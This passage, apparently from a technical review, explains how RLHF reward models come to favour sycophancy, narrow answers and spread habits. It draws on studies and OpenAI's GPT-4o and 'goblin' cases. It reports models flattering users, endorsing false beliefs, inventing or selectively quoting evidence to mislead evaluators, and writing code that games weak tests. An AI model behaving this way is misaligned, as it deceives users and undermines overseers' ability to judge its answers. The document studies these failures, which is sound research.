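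The reward gap favours corrections, so very weak optimisation makes endorsements slightly less common by removing the crude ones. Stronger optimisation favours the tactful endorsements, which score 0.41 points above the corrections. For β below about 10, endorsements become more common than before training, and at β = 0.5 their odds have doubled. A negative $B(x)$ therefore does not protect against sycophancy at the optimisation strengths in this example.

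For $B(x)$ to equal the reward gap, one score per answer must also be able to explain all the raters' choices. Shapira and colleagues construct a case where this fails, with two endorsements, $a$ and $b$, and two corrections, $c$ and $d$. Raters prefer $a$ to $c$ 41.4% of the time and $c$ to $d$ 5.6% of the time. If single scores explained these choices, raters would prefer $a$ to $d$ about 4% of the time, but the actual rate is 12.6%. Because no set of scores matches all the raters' choices, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives endorsements a slightly lower average reward than corrections (a gap of −0.07), even though $B(x)$ is 0.32.

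When the reward model is only slightly wrong, the sign can still be guaranteed. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average error in its predicted probabilities for pairs of an endorsement and a correction, and suppose that all the true and predicted probabilities lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. Then

$$\text{reward gap} \;\ge\; B(x) - \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}$$

If the probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, an average error of 2 percentage points can offset a rater bias of 0.22 in log-odds. A bias of 0.24, which corresponds to a 56% chance of winning, would therefore be just enough to guarantee a gap in favour of endorsements. It would not be enough if the average error were 3 points.

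It is less clear why raters would favour endorsements. Shapira and colleagues suggest that supportive answers may feel better, or that raters may share the user's misconception and so prefer answers that match it. If shared beliefs matter, the bias should be strongest when the person who writes the prompt also judges the answers, a practice Lambert questions. Shapira and colleagues therefore predict that independent raters would produce less sycophantic reward models, but they have not tested this.

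### Gaps in open reward models

To measure reward gaps, Shapira and colleagues took prompts from Sharma and colleagues' test set. In each, a user suggests an answer or challenges one the model has given. For each prompt, they sampled 64 answers from a model instructed to support the user's position and 64 from the same model instructed to give the facts and correct the user. Three open reward models trained on human comparisons, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored all 128 answers.

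The reward models gave agreeing answers a higher average score than correcting answers on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The share was similar for all three models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. An average over all prompts would hide the cases where the models favoured agreement.

The researchers then split the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-n to answers that a different policy gave without instructions to agree with or correct the user. As $n$ grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the gap favoured agreement and fell on the others. Some connection was likely because the same reward model had measured the gap and selected the answers, but the gap was measured on one model's instructed answers and still predicted the direction of change for another model's ordinary answers. A version of the second policy trained with PPO was also more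 sycophantic than its supervised starting point, but this comparison pooled all prompts and doesn't show that the measured gaps caused the increase.

A model told to support the user may sound more encouraging or hedge less, as well as agreeing more. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the gap may partly reflect a preference for that style rather than for agreement. They did not control for length or strength of sentiment. Not every prompt contained a false belief either; in one of their examples, the user asks for the assistant's favourite colour and suggests blue.

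### A penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose a correction for when developers can't remove the bias from the preference data. They require that training not make the policy endorse false beliefs more often than the reference policy does. Among the policies that meet this requirement, they look for the one closest in KL divergence to the policy ordinary training would produce. They get this policy by subtracting a fixed penalty λ from the reward of every endorsement.

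The size of the penalty follows from the odds formula. Ordinary training multiplies the odds of an endorsement by $m_1/m_0$, the ratio of the average weights of endorsements and corrections. Subtracting λ multiplies these odds by a further $e^{-\lambda/\beta}$. To leave the odds where they started, the two factors must cancel, so

$$\lambda = \max\Big\{0,\; \beta \log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\Big\}$$

In the example with the tactful and crude endorsements, training with β = 0.5 doubles the odds, so the penalty is about 0.35 points. With this penalty, the policy endorses the false belief as often as it did before training, but still learns to prefer tactful endorsements to crude ones and clear corrections to muddled ones. The penalty therefore does not reduce sycophancy that the reference policy already had.

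A separate penalty for each prompt would take a lot of computation and might not carry over to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also derive a single penalty that holds the average rate of endorsement steady, which allows sycophancy to rise on some prompts if it falls on others. Both versions require a way to detect endorsement during training and to determine that the user's belief is false. A detector makes mistakes, and a policy trained against it may learn to endorse beliefs in ways the detector misses, such as by presenting only the facts that support them.

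They proved that this correction is the smallest that meets their requirement, but did not train a policy with it. They cited an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling. This supports the general approach, but doesn't show whether the minimal penalty preserves more of the benefits of RLHF than a cruder one.

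They also see their analysis as a reason to consider feedback from written rules or other models, which need not share raters' biases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that such feedback can introduce its own biases. They asked a language model to write grading rubrics for 20 values, including supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, they then trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, using one rubric that emphasised the value and another that emphasised its opposite.

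After 1,000 steps, each of the 20 models trained to emphasise a value agreed inappropriately more often than its counterpart, at an average rate of 39.9% compared with 36.9%. The rate for a model trained with a neutral judge was 37.9%. The researchers had chosen values likely to favour sycophancy, and 20 randomly chosen values increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others. In a separate test of 14 models, adding a short profile of the user before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points, with no further training. Changes to the reward can therefore address only part of the sycophancy that users encounter.

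### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the best-known public case of sycophancy, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025, and users soon noticed that the model praised poor ideas and encouraged their doubts and anger. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, the company explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

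A simple calculation shows how an added signal could do this. Suppose endorsements of users' mistakes score 0.3 points below corrections on the main reward and 0.9 points above them on a reward learned from thumbs ratings. If developers give the new reward a weight of $w$ and the old one a weight of $1-w$, the combined gap is

$$-0.3\,(1-w) + 0.9\,w = 1.2\,w - 0.3$$

The gap favours endorsements once $w$ exceeds 25%, even though the main reward still penalises them and has up to three times the new reward's weight.

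The new version did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations before release, and the small share of users who tried it appeared to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. None of the evaluations it used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy. The user trials were poorly suited to finding the problem, because people who enjoy agreement would approve of a sycophantic model in a trial for the same reason they give its answers a thumbs-up.

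Shapira and colleagues regard OpenAI's explanation as consistent with their theory. But the explanation is the company's own diagnosis, and the update changed several things at once, so the explanation doesn't show how much the thumbs ratings contributed.

### Wrong answers that raters accept

A policy can also earn approval for a wrong answer by making the error hard to find. Suppose the reference policy's answers are 50% correct, 10% wrong but convincing, and 40% obviously wrong. Raters approve the first two kinds and reject the third, with a reward of 1 for approval and 0 for rejection. With β = 0.5, the trained policy's answers are 76% correct, 15% wrong but convincing, and 8% obviously wrong. Accuracy has improved, but raters now miss about two-thirds of the errors instead of a fifth, and the share of all answers with an undetected error has risen by half.

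Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in people. They trained a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. One version used a reward model trained on people's evaluations of such arguments, and another used a general one trained on Chatbot Arena preferences. They also trained a coding model of the same size. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded the coding model for writing programs that passed the two easiest tests, which imitated the simple checks people had made in a pilot study.

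The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program. They judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which, and earned more for correct judgements. Training raised the share of answers they approved by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed the share that were correct. The false positive rate in the table is the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted, counting only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

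| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | False positive rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

Evaluators did worse than chance after the model was trained with the task-specific reward model. Wen and colleagues report that the trained reading models invented or selectively quoted evidence for wrong answers, while the coding model wrote less readable programs that passed the evaluators' tests but failed others. The coding result comes from a policy optimising an incomplete check and does not depend on a reward model trained on preferences.

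These findings are disputed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reported major bugs that made the training setup unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. In the full critique, they call their own empirical evidence partial but argue that the bugs alone put the conclusions in doubt. The experiments therefore don't establish whether ordinary RLHF makes models more misleading. However, Sharma and colleagues independently found that crowdworkers sometimes preferred a convincing argument for a falsehood to an explanation of the truth, a weakness that such training would exploit.

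### Calibration after training for sycophancy

If a model learns to assert whatever the user believes, its confidence might also track its accuracy less closely. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, tested this by training Qwen3-8B with GRPO to agree with planted wrong answers. The model earned 1 point for agreeing, lost 1 for contradicting and gained 0.2 for hedging, with a bonus of up to 0.5 for confident wording. Sahoo then measured the model's token probabilities on 1,000 MMLU questions and compared them with those of the original model and of a model fine-tuned on correct trivia answers.

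| Model | Accuracy | ECE | 95% interval for ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.6% | 0.097 | 0.075–0.126 |
| Fine-tuned on correct answers | 53.9% | 0.099 | 0.081–0.130 |
| Trained to agree with wrong answers | 54.9% | 0.103 | 0.082–0.135 |

Expected calibration error was highest after the sycophantic training, but the differences from the original model (p = 0.38) and the model fine-tuned on correct answers (p = 0.41) could easily be due to chance. The experiment therefore gives no reliable evidence of the collapse named in the paper's title. A standard recalibration method, fitted on 200 held-out questions, reduced the sycophantic model's error to 0.042, compared with 0.060 for the recalibrated original model and 0.037 for the model fine-tuned on correct answers.

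The result doesn't rule out an effect. Before training, Qwen3-8B corrected the planted error in two of three sampled prompts, and Sahoo suggests that this resistance limited what 750 training steps could change. The study used one model and a hand-written reward much cruder than a reward model's bias. Its test questions were ordinary MMLU items with no user opinion, so they could not show whether the model became overconfident in the wrong answers that users suggest.

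## Questions on which raters disagree

People often disagree about which of two answers is better, even when neither contains an error. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites disagreement rates of 23% and 37% from early data collection at OpenAI and Anthropic. An ordinary reward model reduces these disagreements to a single score for each answer.

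### What comparisons leave out

Suppose 90% of raters slightly prefer answer A, and the other 10% strongly prefer answer B.

| Raters | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 0.9 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.90 | 0.91 |

B has the higher average value, but A wins nine comparisons in ten, so the Bradley–Terry model scores A 2.20 points higher. That gap reflects only how many raters chose A, not how much they cared. If the reference policy gives the two answers equally often, a policy trained with β = 0.5 gives A almost 99% of the time.

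*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical company that trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom have high incomes. The high-income customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This benefits most customers slightly but does much greater harm to the students who need the grant.

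More comparisons would not help, because they don't record how strongly each rater prefers an answer. Suppose everyone values one answer at 0, while half the raters value another at 3 and half at −1. The second answer's average value is 1. If the two halves instead valued it at 1 and −3, its average would be −1, but the comparisons would still split evenly. Siththaranjan and colleagues use this example to prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone. Numerical ratings could recover it if a rating of 3 meant the same to everyone. Averages also give the most weight to whoever feels most strongly, which the researchers warn could be dangerous.

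### Why preference learning amounts to a Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is, what instructions they received or what mood they were in. They prove that ordinary preference learning combines judgements from different contexts using a voting rule called the Borda count, which ranks each option by its average share of wins against the others.

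The proof rests on the condition that holds when training has minimised the Bradley–Terry loss. If the data cover all pairs of answers equally often, then for every answer $a$

$$\sum_{c \neq a} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(c)\big) = \sum_{c \neq a} P(a \succ c)$$

The left side is the number of wins the reward model predicts for $a$ against all other answers, and the right side is the number $a$ actually gets. Raising $r(a)$ raises the predicted number, so answers with more wins must have higher scores.

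This rule can fail to choose an answer that most raters prefer to every alternative. In an example from the paper, 60% of raters value answer C at 10 and the rest value it at 0. Answer D is valued at 3 by 90% of raters, including everyone who likes C, and at 1 by the other 10%. All raters value answer E at 2.

| Answer | Average value | Wins against the other two | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
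| C | 6 | 60% against D, 60% against E | 60% |
| D | 2.8 | 40% against C, 90% against E | 65% |
| E | 2 | 40% against C, 10% against D | 25% |

C has the highest average value and wins both of its comparisons, but D gets the highest score because it beats E so often. The best Bradley–Terry fit puts D about 0.15 points above C and predicts that raters prefer D to C 54% of the time, but 60% prefer C. Without the comparisons with E, C would score higher than D.

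Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences, a known weakness of the Borda count. If a fifth of the people who like C best falsely claimed to prefer E to D, D's average win rate would fall to 59% and C would come first.

Developers could apply other rules to the same data. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that some, including one that counts how many head-to-head contests an answer wins, need only the win rates between pairs of answers, which a classifier could learn. However, Lambert cites Arrow's impossibility theorem in *Lecture 8* of his online course, by which no voting rule can meet all of a short list of basic fairness conditions. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) also cites Dai and Fleisig's objection that the comparison with voting is imperfect, because an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can produce an enormous range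 of answers and changes as developers collect more data.

### Predicting a distribution of rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of values for each answer. One version outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and is trained on the assumption that

$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

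where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose an answer's mean is 1 point below its rival's. If both have a standard deviation of 0.5, it wins 8% of comparisons. If its own standard deviation is 3, it wins 37%. An answer that sometimes beats much better ones and sometimes loses to much worse ones therefore gets a wide distribution. The other version assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced values.

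The width represents disagreement among raters, not the reward model's uncertainty about unfamiliar answers. The means can still differ from the true average values because the impossibility result also applies to this method.

The researchers tested both versions on HH-RLHF, in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They trained reward models from Llama 2 7B on labels that did not show which instruction the rater had followed. For the version with a mean and standard deviation, differences between answers explained 89% of the estimated variation in value after training on helpfulness labels alone, 77% after training on harmlessness labels alone, and 53% after training on both. The drop with both sets of labels shows that the method detected the conflict between them.

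They then scored 187 pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. Each pair had one safe answer and one harmful answer. The cautious scores in the table use the first percentile of the predicted distribution instead of its mean.

| Reward model | Labels | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
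| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and standard deviation | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, cautious score | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten values | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, cautious score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The best cautious score ranked the harmful answer higher in 25 pairs, compared with 47 for the ordinary reward model trained on both sets of labels. It was two points less accurate than that model on helpfulness. Both new models did worse than the ordinary one when their mean scores were used instead, so the improvement came from the caution.

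The prompts in the original data usually reveal whether the rater was judging helpfulness or harmlessness, so the researchers created part of the disagreement themselves by having GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the pairs by the opposite standard. GPT-3.5 agreed with the human raters 63% of the time when it used the same standard as they did. The researchers didn't train a policy, which might have found harmful answers with high cautious scores. Scoring answers by a low percentile favours those that hardly anyone dislikes. This suits dangerous requests, but on contested subjects it could favour bland answers over informative ones.

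### Preference collapse

Even when the reward model captures exactly how raters are divided, training can remove that division from the policy's answers. Suppose raters split 60 to 40 between two answers, so the reward model scores the majority's answer 0.41 points higher. If the reference policy gives both answers equally often, training with β = 1 reproduces the 60–40 split, while training with β = 0.1 makes the policy give the majority's answer 98% of the time. The table also includes reference policies that already favour one answer.

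| Majority answer's share under the reference policy | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 20% | 87% |
| 50% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 90% | 93% | 95% | 99.8% |

Strong optimisation favours the majority's preference, while weak optimisation preserves whatever the reference policy already favoured. Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the policy virtually ignores a minority's preference. With no penalty for departing from the reference policy, a majority of 51% is enough to cause it. They cite Santurkar and colleagues, who found that language models often put over 99% of their probability on the dominant opinion.

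To measure how strongly reference policies favour one answer over another, the researchers sampled pairs of answers from Llama 2 7B and compared their probabilities. In most pairs, one answer was far more probable than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that length is partly responsible, because each extra word multiplies an answer's probability by a number below 1. The probabilities of individual answers are therefore a poor guide to a model's opinions, since a model might express the same view in thousands of ways, each extremely improbable, and still express it half the time.

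Their remedy is to replace the KL penalty with a term that rewards variety, $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$. The objective can then be rewritten as

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y) - \log \pi(y \mid x)\big] = \log \sum_{y'} e^{r(x,y')} - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{match}}), \qquad \pi_{\text{match}}(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{r(x,y')}}$$

The sum doesn't depend on the policy, so the best policy is $\pi_{\text{match}}$. It produces the two answers in the example in a 60:40 ratio, whatever probabilities the reference policy gave them. Xiao and colleagues prove that no other penalty achieves this, except versions with added terms that don't change the optimum.

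The method produced unnatural text when applied directly. Nearly all possible strings of words are meaningless, and without the reference policy, only the reward model's scores discourage them. Perplexity, which is usually low for fluent text, was over 2,300 for the small model OPT-1.3B, compared with about 7 after standard RLHF. The researchers therefore kept the KL penalty for answers to which the reference policy assigns low probability and used the new term only for the rest.

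With β = 1, this version reduced the mismatch between Llama 2 7B's preferences and the reward model's, measured as a KL divergence, from 2.23 to 1.57. But answers became more than twice as long on average, and perplexity rose from 4.82 to 5.64. The researchers' measure of variety fell from 1.05 to 0.79, although the new term was meant to encourage it.

Matching the raters is also not always desirable. If 10% of raters prefer a wrong name for the South African president, a matching policy gives that name 10% of the time. Xiao and colleagues want matching only for questions without a single correct answer, so developers would need to identify those questions. Even on those questions, matching can satisfy fewer people than always giving the majority's answer. With a 60–40 split, a user gets the answer they prefer 52% of the time under matching and 60% of the time under the majority's answer.

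### A shared taste for familiar text

When raters' opinions on the substance of two answers cancel out, any preference they share can decide which answer scores higher. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that raters share a typicality bias, a preference for familiar text, and that this bias is a major cause of mode collapse, the tendency of trained models to give much the same answer every time. They report finding the bias in preference datasets. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), raters tended to favour answers to which base models assign higher probability, even when the answers were equally correct, and collecting more data does not remove this kind of bias.

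A weak bias can narrow a policy's answers considerably. Suppose the reward is an answer's quality $q$ plus $\alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, so that more probable text scores higher. Substituting this into the exact solution gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{\,q(x,y)/\beta}$$

If α is 0.5, raters choose the more typical of two equally good answers 59% of the time when it is twice as probable as the other. With the same α, if the reference policy produces three equally good jokes 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, training with β = 0.5 raises the share of the most common joke to 66%, and training with β = 0.1 raises it to 95%. Without the bias, the shares would stay the same.

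Zhang and colleagues' remedy needs no training. The user asks for several answers with their probabilities, such as five jokes about coffee instead of one. Zhang and colleagues report that this gives 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity in creative writing as direct requests. The result fits the earlier finding that instruction-tuned models can describe distributions they can't sample from.

The probabilities may contribute little to the gain. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method's original prompt with a plain request to list all the answers. On simple questions with many valid answers, up to 100 answers from GPT-4o covered 78% of the possibilities with the original prompt and 93% with the plain request. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the figures were 89% and 92%.

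It is also uncertain how much typicality bias contributes to mode collapse. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. After preference training, every answer to a given question meant the same thing for 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. This result and Kirk and colleagues' measurements of lost diversity suggest that preference training reduces variety, but they don't show which feature of the preferences is responsible. Dymetman's experiment showed that strong optimisation can reduce variety even when the reward has no bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that models can also be more varied than the data they are supposed to match, depending on the model and dataset.

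Some researchers change the training instead. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes two such methods. DivPO selects training examples to keep answers that are good but rare, and CRPO rewards novelty and surprise as well as usefulness.

### Differences between raters and within one rater

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) summarises several studies that measured stable differences between groups of raters. Sap and colleagues found that raters' beliefs and identities affected which texts they labelled toxic. Santy and colleagues found that language datasets and models agreed disproportionately with Western, white, college-educated and younger people. Davani and colleagues found that, on subjective tasks, models that kept individual raters' judgements separate could outperform models trained on majority votes. These studies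 concern labelled language data in general, so they don't show how large the differences are in the comparisons used for RLHF. The Community Alignment results are more direct evidence, because reward models trained without data from less-educated users predicted those users' choices poorly.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's own subject is change within the same rater. They propose that stress or distressing work could alter what raters reward, for example by making immediate emotional reassurance more attractive. If $p_s$ is the probability that a rater in state $s$ prefers $y$ to $y'$, the reward model learns from the average over all the states in which people worked:

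$$\bar p(y \succ y' \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[p_s(y \succ y' \mid x)\big]$$

Effects that vary independently around a stable preference would largely cancel out in a large dataset, but a persistent shift in one direction would not. Suppose rested raters are evenly split between a reassuring answer and a measured one, but exhausted raters choose the reassuring answer 70% of the time. If exhausted raters supply a third of the labels, raters prefer the reassuring answer in 57% of comparisons overall. A policy that initially gave the two answers equally often would give the reassuring one 94% of the time after training with β = 0.1.

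Raters who share working conditions may also make the same errors, and checking whether they agree would not reveal those errors. Shared errors also reduce the amount of independent evidence. By a standard formula, if the errors of 1,000 raters have a correlation of only 0.01, their average is about as precise as that of 91 independent raters.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis and have not measured such an effect. Most public evidence of strain among these workers comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and much less from preference ranking. The same people may do both jobs, but preference datasets rarely record workload, breaks or what a rater had just read. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose five testable predictions and a plan for auditing public models' answers for features such as early and intense reassurance. An audit of answers alone could not establish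 the cause, since rested raters may like reassurance too. Testing some of the predictions also requires data that only the companies hold.

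## How rewarded habits spread to other prompts

Developers sometimes reward a behaviour on only some prompts, such as wordplay when a user has chosen a playful persona. The behaviour can still become more common on other prompts, which the covariance rule does not predict. This happens because the same weights produce every answer and developers train later models on earlier models' answers.

### Shared weights

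A simplified model shows how the spread works. Give each prompt $x$ a list of features $\phi(x)$, and suppose that the log-odds of some habit appearing in the answer are a weighted sum of those features. If the habit earns $\Delta$ extra points on prompt A, a small training step of size $\eta$ on A alone changes the log-odds on another prompt B by

$$\eta\,\Delta\;p_A(1-p_A)\;\phi(A)\cdot\phi(B)$$

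where $p_A$ is the current share of answers to A that show the habit. The change on A itself has $\phi(A)\cdot\phi(A)$ as its last factor. The more features the two prompts share, the more of the change carries over to B, even if B never appears in training.

Suppose prompts A and B both ask for an explanation, but only A has the playful persona switched on. If each of these facts is one feature, then $\phi(A) = (1,1)$ and $\phi(B) = (1,0)$, so training on A raises the log-odds of a habit half as much on B as on A. If training multiplies the odds of the habit by 16 on A, it multiplies them by 4 on B. A habit would then go from 1% to 14% of persona answers, and from 0.1% to 0.4% of ordinary ones.

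Training on ordinary prompts as well may do little to stop this. Suppose the habit lowers the score on B by as much as it raises the score on A, and the two prompts are equally common in training. Each prompt's influence is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of its answers that show the habit. If $p$ is 10% for A and 0.1% for B, A's influence is about 90 times as strong as B's, because the policy so rarely shows the habit on B that the penalty seldom applies.

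### Reused answers

Developers often sample answers from one model to fine-tune the next, or to build new comparisons. If those answers show a habit, the next reference policy has it before reinforcement learning begins. The KL penalty then no longer pulls the policy toward behaviour without the habit.

With β = 1, a reward gap of 1.1 points triples the odds of a habit if the answers are otherwise alike. A habit that appears in 0.1% of answers therefore rises to only 0.3% after one generation of models. If each generation starts from the previous one's answers and trains on the same reward, the habit appears in 2.6% of answers after three generations and 7.5% after four, even though no single policy moved far from its own reference.

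### Creature metaphors in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case that may have involved both routes. One of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose, "Nerdy", had a system prompt with instructions to use playful language. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The words became even more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked for the cause.

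ChatGPT's Nerdy style produced 2.5% of its responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", about 78 times the rate per response elsewhere. OpenAI then took answers generated during reinforcement learning and compared those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with other answers to the same task. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score answers containing those words higher, with a positive difference in 76.2% of the audited datasets. OpenAI did not publish the size of the difference.

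OpenAI also tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both conditions, although the Nerdy reward applied only with the prompt. For a rare habit, equal proportional increases mean nearly equal changes in log-odds. In the simplified model, this would happen if the two conditions shared almost all the features that drove the habit, so that the persona prompt did little to confine it.

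OpenAI infers from these measurements that the habit transferred from Nerdy training. That explanation fits the parallel rise well, but another reward in the same run could also have raised both rates, and OpenAI reports no run without the Nerdy reward. It also doesn't explain why the reward favoured creatures. Playful answers may have contained more of them, which would make this another case of confounded features.

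The evidence that reused answers spread habits is weaker. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning data. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. But its training began before OpenAI found the cause, so the faulty reward may have contributed directly as well as through the data.

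*Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review, defines a tic as a recurrent expression only weakly tied to what the exchange requires. It argues that raw frequency cannot identify a tic without a comparison to similar kinds of writing. OpenAI found, for example, that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. The concentration of "goblin" in one personality is therefore better evidence of a tic than the 175% rise in the word's use.

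The company retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. These steps came too late for GPT-5.5, so the company added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which forbids mentioning goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the user's query.

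OpenAI does not say whether the Nerdy reward came from human comparisons, written criteria or something else, so the case is evidence about how rewarded habits spread, not about what raters like. A controlled test would introduce the habit deliberately. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) creates data suitable for such a test by having a small Qwen model answer ordinary requests under a prompt that begins like the Nerdy one but also tells the model to always include a goblin.

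### Training one trait and measuring the others

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, measured this kind of spread across 24 traits, including sycophancy, certainty and cooperation. They raised one trait at a time in three models and scored the other 23. Depending on the run, they raised the trait with supervised fine-tuning on 50 example answers, with GRPO using a language model's score for the trait as the reward, or by changing only the prompt.

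Among runs that succeeded in raising the trait they trained, the median run changed the other traits by an average of 27% as much as the trained one. Some of this is unsurprising, since traits such as power-seeking and self-preservation overlap. Less predictably, supervised fine-tuning on cooperative answers made all three models more willing to comply with harmful requests.

The pattern of side effects depended on the training method. Changes in one model had a rank correlation of 0.71 with those in the other two under supervised fine-tuning, and 0.63 under GRPO, but the correlation between the two methods on the same model was only 0.42. Developers therefore can't assume that a reward will spread a habit in the same way as example answers do. The side effects are also hard to predict. When Claude Opus 5.5 was given the test definitions but not the results, its predictions for supervised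 fine-tuning had a correlation of about 0.35 at best with the actual changes.

Part of the change had little to do with the trained trait. After supervised fine-tuning, the average effect of training on the other traits correlated at 0.58 with the observed changes. One model, Qwen3.5-9B, moved towards its base model whichever trait was trained, which suggests that further training was undoing some of its earlier post-training. Hunter and colleagues ran each combination only once. The GRPO rewards came from the same language model that scored the results, and none came from human preferences.

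### Supervised fine-tuning and RLHF on unfamiliar prompts

In an early study, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared how well useful behaviour carries over to other prompts with supervised fine-tuning, best-of-16 sampling and RLHF. All the models were built from Llama 7B. The researchers trained one set to summarise Reddit posts and tested it on both Reddit posts and news articles. They also tested a set of instruction-following models, released by an earlier project, on a broader collection of instructions and on requests with several linked steps. They used GPT-4 to judge whether each answer was better than a reference answer.

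RLHF beat supervised fine-tuning on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts, but its performance did not always fall less on the unfamiliar ones. On news articles, performance fell by about the same amount for all three methods. On multi-step requests, the hardest change for the instruction models, it fell much less for RLHF. The reward model for summaries also transferred well, with 75.8% accuracy on Reddit comparisons and 71.6% on news.

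On 25 news articles, GPT-4 preferred the RLHF summary to the reference 24% of the time and the supervised summary to the reference 8% of the time. Human labellers preferred each to the reference 30% of the time. The sample is tiny, but it gives no sign that people shared GPT-4's preference for RLHF.

Kirk and colleagues also measured variety, both among 16 answers to one prompt and among single answers to many prompts. The table gives results for summaries by the largest model they used from OPT, an older Meta model family. Higher scores mean more variety.

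| Measure, 6.7-billion-parameter model | RLHF | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct word sequences, same prompt | 0.07 | 0.79 |
| Differences in meaning, same prompt | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| Distinct word sequences, different prompts | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Differences in meaning, different prompts | 0.73 | 0.73 |

If all 16 answers to a prompt were identical, about one in 16 of their word sequences, or 0.06, would be distinct. The RLHF model therefore gave almost the same summary every time.

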